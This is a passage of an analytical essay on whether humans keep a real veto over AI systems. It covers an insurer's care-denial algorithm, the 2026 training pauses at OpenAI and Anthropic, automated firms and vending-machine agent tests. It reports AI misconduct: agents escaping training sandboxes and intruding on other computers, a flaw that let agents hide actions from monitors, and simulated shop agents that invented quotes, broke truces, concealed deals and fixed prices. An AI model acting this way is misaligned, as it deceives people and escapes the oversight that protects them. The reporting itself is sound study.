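UnitedHealth's case is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about whether the software makes decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

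The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. A spokesperson for Optum, part of UnitedHealth, said the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions, only to help inform families and care providers about what a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Even if Optum is right, its staff could have made every decision and still had little freedom to veto the tool's projections. The news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average rather than to each patient, an employee could give one patient an extra week but would have to shorten other patients'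 stays to compensate. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline.

The best-known figure in the case, a 90% error rate, covers only denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those won. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 90% of all denials were wrong. If the alleged figures are right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

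The software's effect is also hard to separate from that of the insurer's other policies. Federal investigators found that patients won 97% of appeals over skilled-nursing care that naviHealth had handled, compared with about 95% of all skilled-nursing appeals. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer brought in the company and its software together, so either could be responsible for the increase.

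The financial incentive is clearer, because the insurer rarely bears the cost of a wrong denial and so has little reason to pay for careful review. By the complaint's figures, UnitedHealth would end up paying for fewer than two in every 1,000 treatments it denied. Across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten.

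Lawsuits could change this calculation, but they are slow. The Lokken case began in November 2023. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The order, issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, the pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care, and the work of its internal AI review board. The court will decide later whether the software makes coverage decisions.

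In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs objected that it was more than a year too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). They had not yet asked the court to let them represent other patients. So an insurer that saved money by weakening its veto in 2019 would have kept the savings for at least seven years before any judgment in this case.

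### Telling a working veto from a nominal one

Time per decision is the easiest thing to check. If Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds per decision, as alleged, they could not have read the patients' files. But a longer time doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, and much of that could have been waiting. Averages can also hide how little time most cases received. A reviewer who spends an hour on one case and a second on each of 999 others averages 4.6 seconds per case.

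The refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 1% of decisions are bad, a reviewer who refuses 1% might be catching all of them or choosing at random. Reviewers are more likely to be catching bad decisions if they refuse more often when the system gets worse, for example after a faulty update that nobody has told them about.

An insurer could also send a random sample of its denials to an independent doctor, including denials that no patient appealed. A sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about 7 percentage points, which is much narrower than a range from 0.18% to 99.98%. If the independent doctor often disagreed with the denials, the original reviewers were refusing too few of the system's recommendations.

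Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors to keep reviewers alert. This would also directly measure the share of bad decisions a reviewer catches. An insurer could create a fictional patient whose treatment the plan clearly covers, have the system recommend a denial, and see whether the doctor signs it. A software company could add a realistic fault to a pull request, as long as it removed the fault before release. Both tests would also need to include sound decisions, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error.

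Fifty planted errors would be enough to identify a purely nominal veto. If the reviewer caught none, we could be 95% confident that the true catch rate was below about 6%. If the reviewer caught 30, the true rate would probably be between 46% and 74%. Reviewers may become less vigilant as the AI system becomes more reliable, as Bastani and Cachon's model predicts, so the firm would have to repeat the test. No published study appears to have run this test on code reviewers who check AI-written changes or doctors who sign an insurer's denials.

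A firm could also test understanding by asking reviewers to explain a change they approved the day before. A reviewer who can't say what the change does was relying on the author or the AI reviewer. Reviewers would struggle to fake their way through this test by leaving a file open or refusing a fixed number of requests each week.

None of this is much use if the reviewer lacks the authority to stop the work. A law that requires a human decision (see "Laws and agreements that bind every competitor") doesn't guarantee that the person is free to disagree. We would want to know whether refusals are upheld, how quickly one person can halt a whole batch, and what happens to that person afterwards. The pay and disciplinary records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show whether employees were penalised for keeping patients in care longer than nH Predict had projected.

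## AI developers that halted or withdrew their own systems

A firm whose reviewers approve nearly everything may still be able to switch off a whole system. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each stopped some of their work on new models, although they were competing to have the best one. These stoppages are the best available evidence of what an AI developer loses by using a shutdown veto. The evidence comes from case reports rather than experiments, and the firms themselves supplied most of the details.

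Most of the stoppages came after AI agents in tests or training got past the restrictions meant to contain them, sometimes breaking into other organisations' computers.

| Developer | What it stopped | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
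| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September |
| Anthropic | The start of training for a new base model | More than a month, disclosed 26 October |

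Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting good results, appears often in the table because that is when capable models practise using real tools.

### OpenAI's pauses

Besides the incidents, OpenAI's test results gave it a reason to slow down. They suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August the company slowed Astra's development, as its own safety framework required, and told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

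*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its model training. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause interrupted part of OpenAI's research but not its sales. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

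The September pause was shorter but covered more. It began on 20 September, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, and ended 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also cut its most advanced training off from the live internet, as it explained on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages. This restriction has outlasted the pause, and if stored pages prove a poor substitute for the real web, it may hinder OpenAI more than the pause did.

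The least certain case is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up only this version. Some weeks later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi was looking forward to version 6.2.

### Thirty minutes to decide

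OpenAI also changed how its staff stop a single training run. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

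At OpenAI, doubt is supposed to count in favour of stopping, which reverses the usual default for a person on the loop. At Zalando, for example, the software's price stands if the category manager does nothing. OpenAI's default should make automation bias less dangerous, but 30 minutes is a long time for software, as Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

The arrangement also depends on the detectors, because staff can't veto an action that no detector has flagged. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting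 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

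Anthropic disclosed the longer delay on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus that a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. It had postponed pre-training, the first stage of building a new model, by more than a month. It did so to protect its technology from theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* explains, not to correct anything the model had done.

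Anthropic's longest known delay is weaker evidence of restraint than its shorter pause in risky training. Even a firm that cared only about profit might wait a month to prevent a rival from stealing a finished model and gaining years of its work. Outsiders would also benefit from the delay if the thief would otherwise have misused the model. The pause in training protected other people's computers more than Anthropic's own.

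### The bill for stopping

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes the cost of the pause itself.

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more in late revenue than in computing power. If a new model would add $25 billion a year to the developer's sales, releasing it two weeks late postpones about $1 billion of revenue. The developer may recover much of this later if its customers wait.

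OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring checks use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they cover. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a developer with that bill monitored a quarter of its computing at OpenAI's rate, it would pay about $450 million extra every six months. Because this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, competition should put more pressure on developers to cut monitoring than to cut pauses.

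OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would also affect customers, sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For companies that run Astra through their own software, the task simply stops. An agent left working overnight could stop at midnight because of a false alarm, and the company might not find out until morning.

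Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough estimate of the revenue at stake in another veto, the power to refuse a customer. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so it has a financial reason to investigate slowly. It expects the share of revenue from such customers to fall as enforcement improves.

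### Rivals' releases and reported revenue

Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. During the 11-day pause in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. By then, OpenAI had shelved the model that might have competed with it.

Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, compared with just over $40 billion in a report from mid-August. This suggests that customers did not leave quickly, but the $70 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. Even if it is right, OpenAI released Astra between the two reports, and nobody knows how much more the company would have earned if it had done so earlier.

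Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its filings. Its revenue grew 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, after more than doubling in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

The slowdown has better explanations than Anthropic's pauses. thezvi mentions several unpopular Claude models, customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and the strength of Astra. Astra may have taken customers from Anthropic even though OpenAI had delayed it for safety reasons.

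### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can put pressure on a developer without leaving. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. On 28 April, after public complaints, OpenAI began to reverse the change.

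OpenAI wrote that May that launching the update had been the wrong call. It promised to block future launches over concerns like those the testers had raised, even when the numbers looked good. The shutdown veto worked quickly, but the testers had no veto in practice over the April release, because they could report a problem but not stop the launch.

OpenAI faced market pressure both to keep the update and to withdraw it. Users in the trial preferred the flattering version, probably because flattery is pleasant and its harm takes longer to appear than a short trial lasts. The wider public then reacted against it. A developer that relied only on trials would have kept the update.

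In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when by its own count 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, so we can't tell whether users would have objected as strongly to a withdrawal on safety grounds. The case does support Hendrycks's claim that systems people depend on are harder to switch off. OpenAI succeeded in withdrawing the model by waiting six months, until hardly anyone objected, but waiting would be a poor solution if a model were dangerous.

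### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense punished Anthropic far more severely for setting limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

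In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its limits. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Hegseth barred its products from his department's supply chain (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The decision cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and stopped other defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the department (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul).

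The lost contract was small for Anthropic, which takes in $200 million in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate. The ban on use by contractors probably did more damage, because it affected companies that had no objection to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's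 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The Washington judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe, they relied on Claude's earlier refusals to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic's earlier objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

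Both sides could claim to be defending human control. Anthropic's limit would have kept a person in decisions to use force, since it considers AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The department feared that a supplier's restrictions would take decisions away from its commanders, and the majority opinion mentions the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The department punished a supplier's veto over its customer. Commanders could still require human approval for every shot, but Anthropic's contract would not oblige them to.

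Other developers now know that such limits can be expensive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could let the government use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. By contrast, an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its own business elsewhere.

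Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

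So far Anthropic has kept its limits, lost its military business and continued to grow. A company that sold mainly to the armed forces would have had to choose between keeping its limits and staying in business.

### A pledge changed in advance

Competition can also weaken a veto before a developer loses any customers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

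Anthropic changed the rule because of what it expected competitors to do. It had never tried a long pause, so it had not lost its position to a rival because of one. Managers who foresee competitive pressure can give way to it on purpose, so Alchian's mechanism, in which practices spread without any manager choosing them, isn't needed to explain the change.

The new condition resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. If several developers are nearly level, as they were for most of 2026, none has a significant lead, so the condition for a pause is never met. The promise to pause could then have no practical effect, even without further changes to its text.

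However, the change weakened a promise and left the power to stop intact. Anthropic paused risky training that summer although no unconditional pledge required it to. The new rule can also be defended on grounds other than profit. If one careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the danger remains and the careful developer has less influence over what happens. People who accept this reasoning usually want all developers to slow down together, a proposal that "Laws and agreements that bind every competitor" examines.

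Anthropic's prospectus also comes close to the pessimists' claim. As thezvi reads it, the company will not slow down on its own, plans to have its AI systems help build their successors, and tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic is describing its own business, but companies write prospectuses partly to attract buyers and partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so they have reasons to describe both their plans and their risks in strong terms. thezvi thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

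### What a long pause by one firm would cost

The known pauses lasted weeks, and we can't multiply their cost to estimate that of a long one. For illustration, suppose two developers have equal revenue and both grow by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. One of them stops growing for *T* quarters and then resumes at the old rate. From then on, its revenue is

1.47^(−*T*)

times its rival's. After a pause of two weeks this is 94%, after six months 46%, and after a year about 21%. No industry grows at such a rate for long, but while it does, a pause that looks trivial at two weeks becomes ruinous within a year.

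The formula probably overstates the cost of a short pause and may understate the cost of a long one. A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, as OpenAI did in August. Customers will hardly notice a two-week delay, but after a year they would be comparing an old model with several newer ones, and the developer's revenue might fall rather than stay flat.

Overlapping pauses also hide how far a developer falls behind by stopping. If both developers in the example stop for the same two weeks, their relative position does not change. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work in the summer of 2026, so neither gained the full advantage it would have had if only its rival had paused. We can therefore learn little from their experience about a developer that stops alone.

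Both firms were also able to wait. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes after the share sale, so outside shareholders cannot force them to hurry. Investors did not seem put off by the pauses or by the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. But Anthropic had paused only briefly, and it had warned investors that pauses could leave it behind its competitors.

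A long pause would strain Anthropic's finances even with this much money. The company has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing over the coming years, and it owes most of it whether or not it uses the capacity. It could use some of the idle training machines to serve customers, but only while customers still wanted its older models. A small developer with proportionally similar contracts and no reserves might run out of money before it finished checking whether its model was safe.

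## Companies run by AI without human managers

The developers that paused their models in 2026 still had people who could decide to stop. A fully automated organisation would have nobody below the owners who could make that decision. If fully automated organisations grew faster than other companies, human vetoes would become rare even if every company that had one kept it.

### Why automated companies might grow faster

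In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argues that if AI systems come to outperform people at basically all jobs, companies will have strong economic reasons to let those systems make decisions as well as carry them out. Companies run by AI could decide much faster. They would also be easier to manage, because AI systems don't need the same pay and motivation as people. Schulman thinks the same might apply to armies and governments.

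How much a company gains from faster decisions depends on what else it has to wait for. Suppose a new product needs approval from five managers in turn, who take two days each. If a factory then needs 60 days to make it, AI managers that decide instantly would cut the total from 70 days to 60. If the product is software that AI systems can write in a day, the total would fall from 11 days to one. Automated companies should therefore have a large advantage in software and a much smaller one in construction or farming.

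The ability to copy managers may matter even more than speed. A company's best manager today can do only one person's work, whereas an automated company could run thousands of copies of a successful AI manager. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive, and the copies pooling what they learn. An automated company could also copy whole teams.

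Copying automated companies would strengthen selection between companies. One of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection is that offspring resemble their parents. Human companies meet it poorly because a successful company can't reproduce its staff and habits in a new one, whereas an automated company could do so almost exactly. But the copies would also share its faults. If an AI manager with 30,000 copies misjudges one kind of contract, every copy will misjudge it, and a mistake that would have been confined to one manager could cause a rare, extreme loss.

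Saving money is a weaker argument for replacing human managers, at least those at the top. Dwarkesh suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, since one good decision could be worth billions. A human chief executive's salary would be trivial by comparison, so the company would gain by removing her only if she slowed it down or made its decisions worse. Dwarkesh is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

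### Approval with a test of understanding

Schulman proposes what he calls a leash. Developers would build AI systems that ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a very large payment or firing someone. Before the person could approve, the system would have to explain the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, teach them any background they lacked, and perhaps quiz them. This would guard against a nominal veto, since a reviewer who understood nothing would fail the quiz.

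How much human approval slows a company down depends on which actions count as consequential, since a person who spent half an hour on each approval could handle only about 16 a day. Schulman expects a lot of pressure to drop the approval requirement because of the delay. He worries even more that regulators would use it to stop AI systems from doing useful work. He compares this to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

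### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how humans could lose control of a whole economy. His story begins with software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with each other, because they can make deals faster than companies run by people. Manufacturers with robots join them, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

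At first people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without the paper trail they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

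Critch also tells other versions of the story. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who gives in to it first. On this view, persuading one company to keep its veto would achieve little.

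Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the story doesn't explain why AI chief executives that really served their shareholders would stop giving them the proceeds. He argued that such a system would warn its board of the danger, and would try as hard to secure drinking water for its owners as steel for its factories. Companies that cared only about growth might reinvest a little more, but Christiano thinks preserving human values would reduce efficiency only slightly.

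A small calculation supports him. Suppose two companies each earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays 1% of its profits to its human owners and reinvests the rest. The second company grows by 19.8% a year instead of 20%, and takes about 415 years to fall to half the size of the first. But the owners' share would have to be small, because if they took half of the profits, this would take only eight years.

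But this calculation is about who receives the profits, not who can veto decisions. A company can pay its owners quickly, but asking for their approval takes time. Critch's answer to Christiano depends on this difference. He imagines a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to keep the company's decisions in line with the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can strike a deal that binds them all.

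The AI system in this exchange does what its board asks, and the board itself gives up the veto. Even making AI systems completely obedient would therefore not be enough to preserve the veto.

### Owners who vote but don't understand

There is a similar disagreement about gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people will lose influence bit by bit. Its critics argue that ordinary selfishness would prevent this if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Shareholders and directors like having power, so they would vote against any arrangement that took it away, and they wouldn't need to coordinate with anybody to do so. Most people might still lose their jobs and influence, but on this account power would pass to the owners of capital rather than to AI systems.

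Defenders of the thesis reply that leaders already yield to the pressures on their institutions. A director who insists on slow human decisions will struggle to keep her seat. If she puts her immediate survival first, she may keep it and feel more powerful than ever while she hands decisions to AI systems. They add that investors often know little about what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their firms.

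This reply is more convincing about understanding than about ownership. As the critics point out, people buy shares in companies they know almost nothing about and still receive their share of the profits. An owner has a legal claim to the profits and a vote on who runs the company, and can use both without understanding the company's decisions.

Dwarkesh expects the gap in understanding between managers and shareholders to widen. The AI managers of an automated firm would suddenly know everything about it, while the shareholders would know as much as they do now, "i.e. roughly nothing". The shareholders could still notice falling profits and replace the management, but they couldn't see a growing risk of a rare disaster or object to a decision they had never heard of. They would keep a shutdown veto, though probably a slow one, and their veto over individual decisions would be nominal at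 best.

In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. In the following years, many companies end up with a human board, human employees for some tasks, and effectively no human managers. Many physical workers keep their jobs after their managers lose theirs, until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. The start-up Andon Labs has already tried a small version of this arrangement, in which an AI system manages human staff.

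### From an office shop to a street in San Francisco

Andon Labs began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and moved on to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, its tools included web search, a way to keep notes, and a channel for talking to customers on the office's messaging service.

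The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's staff goaded the agent, called Claudius, into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Business improved in a second phase, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles were introduced together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

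By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the AI agents running them made all the business decisions but could pay Andon Labs' staff to help with ordering and restocking.

Journalists were even more difficult customers than engineers. In The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, they persuaded an agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A manager who had to approve every free item would easily have stopped these giveaways. So would software that blocked sales below cost, similar to the automatic limits that Knight Capital lacked.

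In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna a company credit card and a $100,000 budget. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the interior, and hired two people. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

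Luna's mistakes were fairly ordinary. It ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026).

People did much more than the word "automated" suggests. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, helped with the permits, formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay. When Luna cancelled a shift, people arranged the pay. Andon Labs also said it would step in when needed, so it kept a veto over everything Luna did.

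The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day. If Luna meant $500 in sales, and the goods cost half their selling price, the whole $250 margin would go to rent, leaving nothing for wages. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a reporter who visited in September found no customers, and the shop was still losing money.

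One unprofitable shop is weak evidence about AI managers, because many new shops with human managers lose money too. The founders told Business Insider that they didn't expect a lucrative business. In *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, one of them, Axel Backlund, says that Luna can do each task individually, but that turning a profit may need something more strategic.

Andon Labs also handed a café in Stockholm to an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a promising first two weeks. Distill Intelligence, which collects company news, puts sales at 44,000 kronor, but this figure is unconfirmed and does not measure profit.

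### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs also runs simulations, because tests in real shops are slow and no two shops are alike. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and must deal with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. People design the simulation and choose the goal, but make none of the business decisions.

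Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In July Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

Opus 5 earned about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. If scores kept growing as they did between those two Claude models, they would reach $63,000 in about two and a half years. Two results are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored worse than its predecessors in May, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

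In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents often agreed to truces in their price wars. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices.

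Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. A human manager might have vetoed all of this, but an owner who looked only at the final balance would have had no reason to.

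If dishonest agents earned more, competition between automated companies would favour them, as Hendrycks predicts. Simulation results are mixed. Opus 4.8 largely stopped deceiving others and also earned less, which fits his prediction. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiation and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation, yet Distill Intelligence reports that the model underperformed.

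GPT-5.6 Sol also broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 but earned slightly more. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account comes from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in the comparison. These models differ in much more than honesty, so a better test would run the same model under different rules and compare its profits.

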